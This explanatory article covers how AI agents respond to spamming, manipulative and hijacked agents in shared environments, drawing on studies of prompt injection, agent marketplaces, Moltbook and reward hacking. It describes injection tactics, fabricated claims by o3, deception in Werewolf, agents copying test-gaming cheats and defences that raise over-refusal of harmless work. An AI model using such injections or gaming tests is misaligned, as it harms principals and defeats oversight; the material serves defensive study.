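# How AI agents should respond to spamming and bad-faith agents in shared environments

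## What is a bad-faith agent, and what responses are available?

Software agents built on large language models now interact in forums, marketplaces, code repositories and message channels. A shared environment is a place where agents run by different people or organisations can message, observe or affect one another. Some agents flood others with messages, mislead them, use their work without contributing, or follow instructions inserted by an attacker. An agent that encounters such behaviour can reply, stay silent, give less weight to what the other agent says, or end contact with it. The choice affects third parties as well as the two agents involved.

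A language-model agent consists of a large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives) and software that lets the model act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the agent as working in a loop in which it plans a step, takes it with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A shopper who sends an agent to buy lunch is a principal, and so is the restaurant whose agent answers.

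The model's context is one running text that contains the principal's instructions along with web pages, tool results and messages from strangers. The model can therefore follow a sentence in a stranger's message as if it were an instruction. Attackers plant such sentences in a technique called prompt injection.

Reading also costs the principal money, because model providers generally charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counts every link between two agents as an expense for this reason. In its scheme, agents check one another's answers over several rounds. Each agent makes one model call for a first answer, then two per round, one to score the others and one to revise, so *n* agents make *n*(1 + 2*T*) calls over *T* rounds. Seven agents need 49 calls for three rounds, compared with seven calls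 if they work alone. Each scoring call also gets longer with every neighbour whose message the agent has to read.

Such encounters are still more often accidental than planned. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that few companies deliberately link agents to one another. But consumers' own agents had begun to use company services as customers, so a firm that built its chatbot for people may be dealing with agents without knowing it.

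### Four kinds of troublesome agent

A bad-faith agent is one whose messages or actions serve a hidden aim or cause harm to those it deals with, whatever the cause. The definition is based on conduct, so it includes agents even when nobody behind them intends harm.

A spammer sends messages in bulk without caring whether the receiver has any use for them. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two variants that target shared infrastructure. In one, the attacker registers so many agents in a directory that every lookup slows down. In the other, the attacker submits heavy tasks until the server that assigns work fails.

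A manipulator writes to change what the receiver does. It may invent credentials, plant instructions, or repeatedly reject another agent's correct output until that agent starts to produce errors, which Kong and colleagues call agent bullying. The same actor can spam and manipulate at once. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for agents, and 60 of those were duplicate posts from a single actor.

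A defector benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating in return. Reid and colleagues give the example of agents that share a daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent draws on the pool whenever that helps its own task, so the credits run out well before the reset. The agents that used the service modestly then stall along with the rest.

Agents can also be hijacked or faulty. A hijacked agent has an honest principal but is carrying out an attacker's instructions, while a faulty agent is mistaken. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in the AI Village, a public experiment where models from several companies share a workspace. When o3 asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues,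 four agents searched for four days while people kept telling them there was no list.

The receiver usually cannot tell which of these it faces. Lee and colleagues borrow the word "Byzantine" from distributed computing, where it means a participant that may behave in any way. They divide such agents into faulty ones, which follow the rules but get things wrong, and adversarial ones, which do not follow the rules. They assume that the two look the same to the agents on the receiving end, which seems right. A wrong figure looks the same whether it came from an arithmetic slip or someone planted it. To tell the difference, the receiver would need to see the sender's instructions, model or other conversations, which are inside another organisation.

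Watching a counterparty over time helps less than one might hope, because an adversary can behave well until the stakes are high. Reid and colleagues point to a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. Werewolf is a hard case because it is about concealment, and some bad conduct, such as 60 identical posts, is easy to recognise. The cause is hidden more often than the conduct, but the right response depends on the cause. A correction may fix a faulty agent, but it is wasted on a spammer and gives a manipulator information it can use.

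### How such an agent gains influence

There are five routes: being answered, being read, being believed, being passed on, and using up others' budgets.

Answering a message reveals to the sender that somebody is there, and the answer may contain what the sender was after, such as a payment or a piece of private information. Reid and colleagues note that agents instructed to keep something private often disclose it anyway, for instance while justifying a decision. A counterparty can even draw inferences from a pattern of refusals.

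A prompt injection can work as soon as an agent reads it, even if the agent never replies. The planted text enters the agent's context before the agent decides whether to reply, and it may trigger an action other than a reply, such as following an account or sending data elsewhere.

Models, at least those of 2025, trust other agents more readily than they trust people. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested ran a malicious command when another agent requested it, including models that had refused the same command from a human user.

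A message that agents pass on can reach agents the sender never contacted. Some injected text includes an instruction to repeat it to other agents, much as a computer virus copies itself. Messages can also spread this way without injection. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) describes a malicious team member that shifts attention from the user's problem to a related but irrelevant subtask, which the honest members then elaborate on.

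A bad-faith agent can cost another agent's principal money even if that agent neither believes its messages nor replies to them, because the principal pays for the computing used to read them. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025) describes attackers who make the messages between agents progressively longer, so that everyone's computing costs rise.

### The responses

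The table is ordered roughly from mild to severe. "No reply" and all the responses below it are forms of withholding, which means declining to give another agent something it wants.

| Response | What it involves | Routes it closes | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Answering, perhaps to question or correct | None | One agent |
| Public objection | Disputing the message where others can see it | Being believed and passed on, among those whom the objection convinces | One agent, if there is a common channel |
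| No reply | Reading the message and not answering | Being answered | One agent |
| Down-weighting | Letting the message count for less in a decision | Being believed, in part | One agent |
| Filtering | Removing the message before the model reads it | Being read, and therefore being answered, believed or passed on by this agent; most of the reading cost | The agent's operator or the platform |
| Refusing to forward | Leaving the message out of whatever the agent sends on | Being passed on, through this agent only | One agent; a whole group to stop the spread |
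| Delaying | Holding messages back or capping their rate | None fully; it slows all five, and above all the drain on budgets | One agent for its own replies; the platform for everybody's messages |
| Excluding | Ending an agent's access to a partner, a group or the environment | All five, for as long as the agent cannot return under a new name | One agent, a group or the platform, according to scope |

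It is easy to confuse filtering with not replying, or with down-weighting. The scheme of Lee and colleagues shows the difference. Each agent's model gives every incoming answer a score between 0 and 1. The agent then drops some of the answers that score below its own, up to a number *F* that stands for the most bad neighbours it expects to have, and revises its answer in the light of the rest and their scores. Lee and colleagues call the middle step filtering. But the model has to read a message in order to score it, so in the terms of the table this is down-weighting, in some cases down to zero. It stops bad answers from being believed, and it leaves the routes of being read and using up budgets open. (It adds to the bill, in fact.)

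Scoring by the receiver did well at keeping agents from believing an adversary. Lee and colleagues tested seven agents, two of them weak and one adversarial, on commonsense questions. Every agent was connected to every other. Under an older method that trusts each sender's own statement of confidence, average accuracy fell from 69.0% before the exchange to 14.3% after it, because the adversary claimed full confidence. With scoring by the receiver, accuracy stayed at 69.5%. The test used only 30 questions, all with a definite right answer, and a model can score answers to those far more easily than a stranger's account of its own reputation.

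Who is in a position to act depends on the environment. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least common governance that binds any two agents:

- Under singular governance one organisation runs every agent and can shut any of them down.
- Under federated governance several organisations accept shared rules, as in a marketplace. Each controls its own agent, while the agreement or the operator can impose message formats, quotas and suspensions on all.
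- In open environments nobody has authority over the whole. An operator can filter what its own agent reads, cap how much the agent stakes on any stranger, and install circuit breakers (automatic halts once activity passes a limit), but it has no means of removing a bad agent from the environment.

Even when exclusion is possible, it can come late and have limited reach. o3 invented information for months before the AI Village banned it, and the ban applied only in the AI Village. For open environments, Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as a possible adversary. Reputation records might one day allow more trust, but the researchers judge that no deployed system yet resists fake identities and a bias towards praise. Their report lists candidate controls for each kind of failure and leaves the choice to whoever deploys the agent, so it is better evidence of which responses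 are available than of which ones work.

### A purchase with 100 offers

Suppose a purchasing agent's principal wants a particular lunch, from a restaurant with outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The agent receives 100 offers, five of them from one manipulative seller who may be using five names. Accounts that one party controls but presents as independent are called Sybil identities. This example is invented, but *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar simulated market, in which some agents buy for consumers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors.

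In that market, having more offers to choose from hurt buyers even when no seller cheated. When buyers got 100 search results instead of three, consumer welfare (the value of the needs they met minus the prices they paid) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o as the buyer, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The 95 honest offers can therefore also make the purchasing agent choose worse, though the models tested date from 2025 and newer ones may do better.

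The manipulative sellers in *Magentic Marketplace* claimed awards they had not won, made up reviews, warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants, or inserted text disguised as a system instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to all of these tactics. When GPT-4o and two small open models were the buyers, the injected instructions often led them to send every payment to the manipulative seller.

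If the purchasing agent replies to ask for proof of an award, an honest seller with a clumsy listing gets a chance to explain, but the agent has to spend another exchange and may reveal its principal's budget. A public objection, such as a note on the marketplace's review page that the food-poisoning story is false, protects other buyers but doesn't help the agent choose this lunch. If the agent does not reply, the seller gets no sale, but the story about its rivals is already in the agent's context and can still steer it away from the best of the other 95. Down-weighting addresses this, provided the agent can set aside claims it cannot check and instead compare menus, seating and prices.

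Filtering keeps the manipulative seller's story out altogether and saves money. Without filtering, an agent that receives 100 offers of 500 words each reads 50,000 words, 2,500 of them from the manipulative seller. If that seller writes ten times as much per offer, its share of the reading rises from a twentieth to about a third. When the agent sends a shortlist to its principal or to another agent, it can also refuse to forward the seller's wording.

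Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time, so a seller gained more from speed than from a better offer. An agent that delayed its choice until a deadline and then compared all the offers together should remove that advantage, although the experiment did not test this. The purchasing agent can also exclude the seller from its own future purchases, but only the marketplace can exclude it for everyone.

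Suppose the agent's filter stops four of the five manipulative offers and three of the 95 honest ones. The manipulative offer that gets through exposes the agent to one kind of error, answering a bad agent. The three lost offers are the other kind, false positives, in which the receiver treats an honest agent or message as a bad one. A stricter filter might catch the fifth manipulative offer but would probably discard more honest ones. Every response in the table involves this tradeoff. An agent can avoid false positives by answering everybody, including every spammer, or avoid spam from strangers by excluding them all, including the honest ones. False positives are also harder to notice. A principal who gets a bad lunch can complain, but if one of the three discarded offers was the cheapest that met every requirement, the principal overpays, the seller loses a sale, and neither is likely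 to find out.

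## When does withholding replies reduce spam and provocation?

Suppose a sender writes *N* messages at a cost of *c* each. A fraction *r* of the messages get a reply, and each reply is worth *v* to the sender on average. The sender's profit is

*N*(*rv* − *c*)

so sending stops paying only when *r* falls below *c*/*v*. If a message costs a tenth of a cent (*c* = $0.001) and a reply is worth $2, the break-even rate is 0.001/2, or one reply in 2,000 messages.

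If a sender gets one reply per 500 messages and earns $2 per reply, a million messages bring in $4,000. They cost $1,000 to send, which leaves a profit of $3,000. If half of the repliers stop, the profit falls to $1,000, so spamming still pays. The sender can get back to $3,000 by sending three million messages, if it can find that many receivers. For this sender to lose money, more than three quarters of the repliers would have to stop. In general, the share that has to be exceeded is 1 − *c*/(*rv*), where *c* is the cost per message, *r* is the original reply rate and *v* is the revenue per reply. The more profitable the spam, the larger this share is.

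Partial silence still helps because senders differ in how much they gain from replies. Halving the reply rate *r* drives out every sender whose replies were bringing in less than twice what its messages cost. But a single agent barely changes *r* by not replying, and has no effect if it was never going to reply. Raising the cost per message *c* raises the threshold for every sender at once, which is how postage, deposits and rate limits are meant to work.

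### What email spammers earned

Real reply rates can be far lower than one in 2,000. In spring 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely) that sent spam. They altered some of the outgoing emails so that the links led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, then counted the visitors.

One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, the altered emails went to nearly 350 million addresses, and 28 recipients tried to buy something, about one in 12 million. Their orders would have come to $2,732, or roughly $8 per million emails. Spammers for hire charged about $80 per million at the time. At that price, with an average order of nearly $100, a campaign needed one sale in about 1.2 million emails to break even. Storm's sales rate was about a tenth of that, and the shortfall was larger if the pharmacy shared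 its revenue with the spammer, as was usual.

Yet Storm kept sending spam. The researchers' best guess was that the people who ran the botnet also ran the pharmacy campaign. They would have paid no delivery fee, since other people's computers sent the emails, and a sender whose *c* is close to zero has a break-even rate close to zero. The exact rate of sales is uncertain because it is based on 28 sales from one campaign. But the campaign apparently made money even though more than 99.99999% of the addresses produced no sale (spam filters had stopped many of the emails).

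Senders don't weigh the harm to receivers when deciding whether to spam. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise have worldwide gross revenue of about $200 million, or around $1 for every $100 of cost.

### Senders who do not need a reply

The formula assumes that the sender benefits from replies. This is true of a swindler who needs the victim to write back and of someone who enjoys angry answers. Other senders benefit when the receiver follows the message's instructions, even without replying. The Storm botnet also sent emails of this kind, which posed as electronic postcards and directed recipients to a program to download. Running the program added the recipient's computer to the botnet. In the researchers' harmless version, which targeted about 122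 million addresses, 541 computers ran the program, or one per 226,000 addresses. A prompt injection also benefits its sender if the agent follows it, whether or not the agent replies.

A third reason to post comes from outside the conversation. A person may earn a fee for each post, or place links to raise a website's search ranking. An agent's operator may have told it to post every half hour.

All three can go into one expression. Let *q* be the chance that a receiver does what the message asks, *u* what that is worth to the sender, and *w* what the sender earns elsewhere for each message it puts out. Profit per message is then

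*rv* + *qu* + *w* − *c*.

When every receiver stops replying, *r* falls to zero, leaving *qu* + *w* − *c*. If this is still positive, the sender continues, so silence deters only senders who depend on replies.

A receiver can often guess from the message itself how the sender benefits. A sender who asks for a quick chat about an opportunity wants a reply. A message with a link to open or a command to run works only if the reader acts on it, and so does the story about food poisoning at rival restaurants that the purchasing agent found while looking for lunch. A line of code addressed to nobody probably benefits its sender in some other way. The guess can be wrong, but how a sender benefits tends to be easier to see than its motives.

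### How people react to being ignored

Some of the best evidence on people who want attention comes from the comment sections of news sites. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, obtained all 42 million comments and 140 million votes made on four sites (CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop) from March 2012 to August 2013.

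People whose comments do badly may write worse comments to begin with than people whose comments do well. To account for this, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment's words alone, what share of its votes would be up-votes. They then paired comments with the same predicted share, one of which had landed in the top quarter of its site and the other in the bottom quarter. The two commenters also had to have written similar amounts and received similar votes in the past. This gave 35,640 pairs on CNN. For the analysis of posting frequency, the commenters in each pair also had to have been posting at the same rate beforehand.

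Authors with a badly received comment then posted about 30% more often than before. Those with a well received comment posted 20% more often, and those who got no votes posted about 15% less often. If all three groups had started at the same rate, ignored authors would end up posting about a third less than down-voted ones. Down-voted authors also wrote worse comments afterwards and cast more down-votes in the following week. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a community might do better to ignore bad behaviour than to punish it with votes.

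The 15% is the weakest of the three numbers, because the paper describes matching up-voted authors with down-voted ones but no match for ignored ones. People who were already losing interest, or who arrived after a discussion had ended, may account for part of the fall. The 20% is also odd, because the paper's abstract states that positive feedback does not encourage people to write more. The feedback studied was votes, and Cheng and colleagues leave written replies to later research.

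Even so, the direction of the effect fits a sender for whom attention of any kind is part of *v*, since a down-vote at least shows that somebody read the comment. But the effect is too small to silence a determined nuisance, because a person who posts 15% less still posts 85% as much as before.

### The dispute over "don't feed the trolls"

The popular version of this advice is "don't feed the trolls", which means that nobody should react to people who post to provoke, because they want a reaction. Pew Research Center's *Responses to Online Harassment* describes a 2014 survey in which 60% of people who had experienced online harassment said they had ignored the latest incident, and 83% of those thought ignoring it had made things better. Of the 40% who had responded in some way, 75% thought responding had helped.

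That difference seems to favor silence slightly, but the people who ignored harassment and those who responded had faced different kinds. Victims of severe harassment, such as stalking or physical threats, were much more likely to act. Of those who responded, 67% of the people with a history of severe harassment took several steps, against 30% of the others. "Responding" also covers the 47% who confronted the harasser, the 44% who unfriended or blocked the person, and the 22% who reported the matter to the site. Blocking is a way of withholding replies, so the 75% doesn't measure how often arguing back worked. Respondents could also answer without knowing whether the harasser had stopped or moved on to somebody else.

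Science News' *Sometimes it's best to feed the trolls* (2015) gives the case for replying. After Nina Davuluri became Miss America 2014, a Twitter user who had insulted her apologised within hours of rebukes from other users. Around the 2013 election in Kenya, researchers found much less inflammatory speech on Twitter, where users openly shamed it, than on Facebook. The company behind the online game League of Legends sent banned players a card with the evidence against them. Some posted their cards for other players to comment on. More than 70% of those who got a card never offended again after returning.

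None of this evidence isolates the effect of a reply. People remember the apologies and forget the rebukes that had no effect, and Twitter and Facebook in Kenya differed in other ways. The League of Legends players had also just served a ban, and the article has no figure for players who were banned without getting a card. I put more weight on another finding from the game, that roughly half of the toxic messages came from players having a bad day rather than from habitual trolls.

 

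A person who lashed out once may well listen to a correction, and so may a faulty agent. Susan Benesch, who studies inflammatory speech, thinks that trying to change extreme haters is probably futile, but that public replies do influence the larger group in the middle.

Another objection to silence is that some harassers escalate when nobody reacts. A similar pattern occurs in conditioning experiments, where a behaviour often becomes more frequent for a while after its reward stops, then fades. Neither the Pew survey nor the cases in Science News show how often this happens online. One Pew respondent described a person who kept up threats and name-calling in a Facebook group for a long time, although the respondent had dismissed it as trolling.

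Inconsistent silence probably makes escalation worse. If an agent ignores four messages and answers the fifth, a sender who pays a tenth of a cent per message has spent half a cent on a reply worth $2 and learned that persistence works. If the agent ignores insults but answers threats, the sender learns to threaten. Software can follow a rule more consistently than an angry person, provided that the rule carries over between sessions. The agent should still report a credible threat to someone who can act on it, regardless of how silence affects the sender.

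### A social network of agents

Moltbook, a discussion site much like Reddit that opened on 27 January 2026, shows how far these ideas apply to software. Agents post, comment, vote and form communities called submolts. People can only watch the site, but they set up the agents and can tell them what to write.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents take part in Moltbook. They typically run on OpenClaw, a free program that stays active on the owner's computer and works through a list of tasks at set intervals. Once the owner installs a Moltbook add-on, the agent regularly downloads an instruction file from Moltbook and follows its directions to check the feed and perhaps comment or post. An agent can therefore keep posting for weeks without seeking anything from its readers.

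In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They merged ten public collections of Moltbook data into one covering 148,335 agents and just over a million posts from the first month. For each agent, they found the post with the most net up-votes and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. They took a share above 50% as a sign that the reward had made the agent more active. The average share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma (Moltbook's running score of approval) but fell to about 35% towards the middle of the ranking. Even by this standard, only the more popular agents posted more after their most up-voted post than before it.

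The standard itself is doubtful because the expected share depends on how many posts an agent wrote. If votes have no effect on posting and an agent's top post is equally likely to be any of its *n* posts, an average of (*n* − 1)/2 posts come after it, which is a share of (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). That is almost 50% for an agent with hundreds of posts, 43% for one with seven and 33% for one with three. Much of the decline down the ranking could be due only to less popular agents writing fewer posts.

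Changes to the platform could explain the 60% among popular agents. On 5 February, Moltbook began instructing agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours, which gave every agent more occasions to post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, around the time of this change, the share of posts that drew any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% because there were suddenly so many more posts. If posts also began to receive fewer votes, an agent's top post would tend to be an early one, with most of its output still to come. Showing that votes cause agents to post more would require comparing agents that received votes with similar agents that did not, as Cheng and colleagues did with human commenters.

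A second result has the same problem. Feng and colleagues found that 71% of 9,214 agents drifted further from their profile descriptions after their top post. But agents in general drifted from their profiles during their first week, so some of that drift would have happened without any reward.

The fall in comments was also an accidental test of withholding replies. Agents got far fewer responses per post, yet the number of posts rose. The test is a poor one because the new schedule increased posting at the same time, and the extra posts caused the drop in responses per post. But any discouragement from the lack of replies was too weak to offset one changed line in an instruction file.

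### The token flood

Agents using mbc-20, a scheme for creating and trading tokens on Moltbook, are the clearest case of senders who don't need replies. An agent mints tokens by publishing a post with a short piece of code that names the token and the amount. Publishing the post is enough to claim the tokens, so the agent gains nothing more from replies. In the formula, its whole payoff is *w*.

Feng and colleagues counted these posts by searching for the code. They made up 57.2% of all posts in the month. On 9 February alone there were 356,389 of them, 96.0% of everything that agents posted that day. (Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected their own data, place the peak in posting on 11 and 12 February and find it much lower.)

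Over the month, 65.6% of posts got no comment. Silence very likely failed to deter minting, but the figure doesn't show that it failed to deter other kinds of posts, because minting posts may make up most of the unanswered ones. If every minting post went unanswered, minting would account for 87% of the posts without comments, and only about a fifth of the other posts would have gone without one. Feng and colleagues do not report the comment rate for minting posts separately, and there is no group of minters who got many replies to compare with the rest. The figures do establish that a flood of this size can occur where most posts get no answer.

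Cryptocurrency posts also came back after a lull. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that these posts' share of the largest submolt had fallen to 15.1% by late February, then jumped to 53.1% in the week after Moltbook loosened its rules on following other agents and added a puzzle for new posts. Two weeks earlier, Moltbook had told agents not to promote cryptocurrency there, and the daily number of such posts had dropped by 83%. Something else was probably responsible for most of that drop, though Zerhoudi and colleagues credit the instruction. The share of cryptocurrency posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that all other posts dropped by nearly 80% too.

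Some agents did object. In submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 distinct posts discussing the minting. Of these, 305 were complaints, 217 of them blunt and 88 milder. In one of the milder ones, an agent wrote that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the format of the code). At most 305 agents, about 0.2% of the total, wrote these complaints, though others may have complained in comments. There was roughly one complaint for every 2,000 minting posts.

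Feng and colleagues regard the complaints as agents enforcing a norm. Zerhoudi and colleagues see no evidence of enforcement on Moltbook, and note that down-votes on posts came to only 0.6% of up-votes. The second reading is more convincing, because a complaint carries no penalty for a minter, and a script that publishes the same line of code thousands of times doesn't check the responses.

### Provocation among agents

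Feng and colleagues used a language model to label comments on Moltbook that attacked another agent. Most of these comments got no reply, and the replies they did get were mainly neutral. Still, 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Hostility may have spread from the posts to the comments, or some subjects may attract quarrels from the start.

Being ignored did not obviously stop the worst accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues list the ten accounts with the most items that software classified as toxic, manipulative or malicious. One produced 6,654 such items, although it collected only 174 up-votes and no down-votes. Another produced 15,462 and collected 13,350 up-votes. The list does not include how many replies they received.

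Provocative posts, unlike hostile comments, often got replies. On Moltbook, agents with negative karma, which Zerhoudi and colleagues describe as provocative accounts, received comments on 49.6% of their posts, compared with the platform average of 40.4%. Much of the commenting was automatic. When a post got a comment, the first typically arrived within 55 seconds, and most comments had no argumentative connection to the post. At a tenth of a cent per post, and with about half of its posts getting a comment, an account breaks even if getting a comment is worth a fifth of a cent. An agent that comments on whatever is new in its feed therefore gives replies to anyone who wants them. Its operator could prevent this by having it reply only when it has a reason to.

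## When does silence leave other agents exposed?

Protecting other agents can be a good reason to speak up. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that ran on OpenClaw, the program that Moltbook agents typically use. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes how one researcher separately asked two of the agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug's refusal didn't protect Mira, which had no information about it.

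Later, the agents' owner reminded both to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent work in a shared channel. Doug recognised the request in Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was trying the same thing on both of them. Mira said it would stop complying, but the researchers found no lasting record of this decision in its memory files.

Silence doesn't undo the effect of having read a message, and it doesn't stop other recipients from following the message or passing it on. Those recipients also see no objection to it.

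If a harmful message reaches 20 agents and each has a 5% chance of following it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one of the 20 is certain to ignore the message but doesn't warn the others, the chance falls only to 62%. If that agent also warns the other 19, and the warning halves their chance of complying, the overall chance falls to 38%. An agent's silence is enough only when the message can't reach the others by another route.

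### Reading without replying

An agent can come to believe a claim without saying so. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while one or three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked every honest agent for its answer. They tested six models on three sets of questions, chosen so that the false answer almost never came up unprompted.

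Without an adversary, 0.6% of the honest agents ended with the false answer, compared with 44.8% with one adversary and 60.5% with three. With three adversaries, honest agents privately gave the false answer after 51.6% of their turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%, so someone who read only the chat would have greatly underestimated the damage. The most common public response from agents that had privately adopted the false answer was to ignore the claim, and about a fifth of the time they hedged.

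Agents that still had the right answer rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns. In the rest, they kept quiet, hedged or went along with it. This may help explain why a larger group offered so little protection. An honest agent alone with one adversary ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for honest agents in a group of ten, a difference that could be due to chance. The models included small, cheap ones such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and nobody had warned the agents that one of them might be lying, so a group of stronger or better-prepared agents may do better.

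A false belief can also outlast the conversation. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a loop in which an honest agent accepts an invented claim and publishes an article supporting it, and another agent later finds that article in a search. By then, ignoring or even excluding the original sender no longer helps.

### Refusing silently or warning others

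*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that refuse quietly with agents that also raise the alarm. The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents: a project manager, a robot technician and five specialists. After the agents began an ordinary research task, the researchers sent one specialist a malicious message and watched whether it spread. A run failed if an agent made the laboratory robot cause an explosion.

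The researchers tested four defences, giving each to all seven agents. Two were general safety instructions, one to be wary of suspicious messages and the other to alert colleagues as well. The other two were false memories of handling a malicious message. In one memory the agent had only refused, and in the other it had also warned its colleagues. The remembered incidents had nothing to do with explosions (one was a request to send away the laboratory's microscope), so agents could not just match the new message to the old one.

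The researchers used each of the 12 malicious messages three times. This gave 36 runs for every combination of defence and model, or 180 runs per defence across five OpenAI models.

A second experiment measured how much the defences made agents refuse legitimate work. The researchers took 30 agents from undefended runs, each with a history of seven messages, added a defence and gave them six unusual but harmless requests.

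| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless but unusual requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.9% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 47.7% |
| Instruction to be wary and alert others | 87.8% | 39.3% |
| Memory of refusing silently | 83.3% | 12.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 12.4% |

Agents that remembered warning others had 18 explosions in 180 runs, compared with 30 for agents that remembered refusing silently. But the advantage came from one weak model, GPT-4o mini. It had 18 explosions in 36 runs with the silent memory, the same as with no defence, and five with the warning memory. That difference of 13 is larger than the overall gap of 12. Across the other four models, 91.7% of runs with the silent memory avoided an explosion, compared with 91.0% with the warning memory. The silent memory did better on three of the five models. The two safety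 instructions differed by one explosion.

Warnings may matter most when the recipients are gullible, since agents that would have refused anyway gain little from being told to. The warning memory did better than the silent memory only on the two models that had the most explosions under the silent memory. With only 36 runs per model, though, some of this pattern could be due to chance.

The defences' effect on ordinary work depended much more on whether the researchers delivered them as instructions or as memories than on whether they involved a warning. Both instructions made agents refuse far more harmless requests. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o refused 8% of them with no defence and 83% when told to be wary and alert others. The memories caused hardly any extra refusals, perhaps because agents can see from an example what a malicious message looks like, while an instruction to be vigilant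 makes them suspect anything unusual.

These models date from 2023–24, and the experiment covered one laboratory and one kind of attack. Newer models may resist the same messages without any defence, and newer attacks may get past all four defences. Peigné and colleagues also acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. Agents usually reworded the malicious message as they passed it on, so a filter that matches the original wording would miss many of the later versions. This probably applies to newer models and attacks too.

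### Cheating through a shared record

More recent models can pick up bad conduct from one another even when nobody tries to persuade them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

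In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests, one of which was faulty. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work and 7% of those that worked alone.

Those figures are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments. Other OpenAI models followed the same pattern. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

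Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Fewer agents copied it when it was labelled "rejected", but most still did. In another test, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Vaid also had an AI reviewer read the code, and it rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) still cheated.

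Rejection protected so little because the rejected code stayed visible. An "accepted" label suggests that the system permits cheating, and agents often gave this as their reason for copying. Rejection takes away that apparent permission, but the code still shows how to get past a test that every honest solution fails. If this explanation is right, the record's operator should remove the rejected code altogether. Vaid recommends that future research test this.

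Exposure also affected later work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%. A fresh context may therefore protect an agent that has read something harmful better than its own silence does.

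### Whether honest agents' warnings worked

Vaid's largest experiment offers the closest comparison between silence and warning. It used networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' code. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and no submission carried a label. In some networks the honest agents submitted correct code and said nothing, while in others they also posted warnings that the test was faulty. After three rounds of spread, 30% of agents were cheating in the silent networks and 12% in the networks with warnings.

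These percentages come from one programming problem. On the second problem Vaid tried, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The benefit of a warning depends on how tempting the bad behaviour is.

Honest work could even make cheating more likely when nobody explained why it had failed. When agents saw a record of six honest teammates failing the faulty test, 14% cheated, although the record contained no cheat to copy. None cheated when the record was empty. The agents could see that honest work had failed but not that the test was faulty.

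The timing of a warning made a large difference. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. A second warning also helped. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings.

Where the warning appears may also matter. A message in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. A note in the record, above the code of an honest agent that had given up on the task, only cut it from 81 to 78. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the cheat was unlabelled in the chat test and accepted in the record test.

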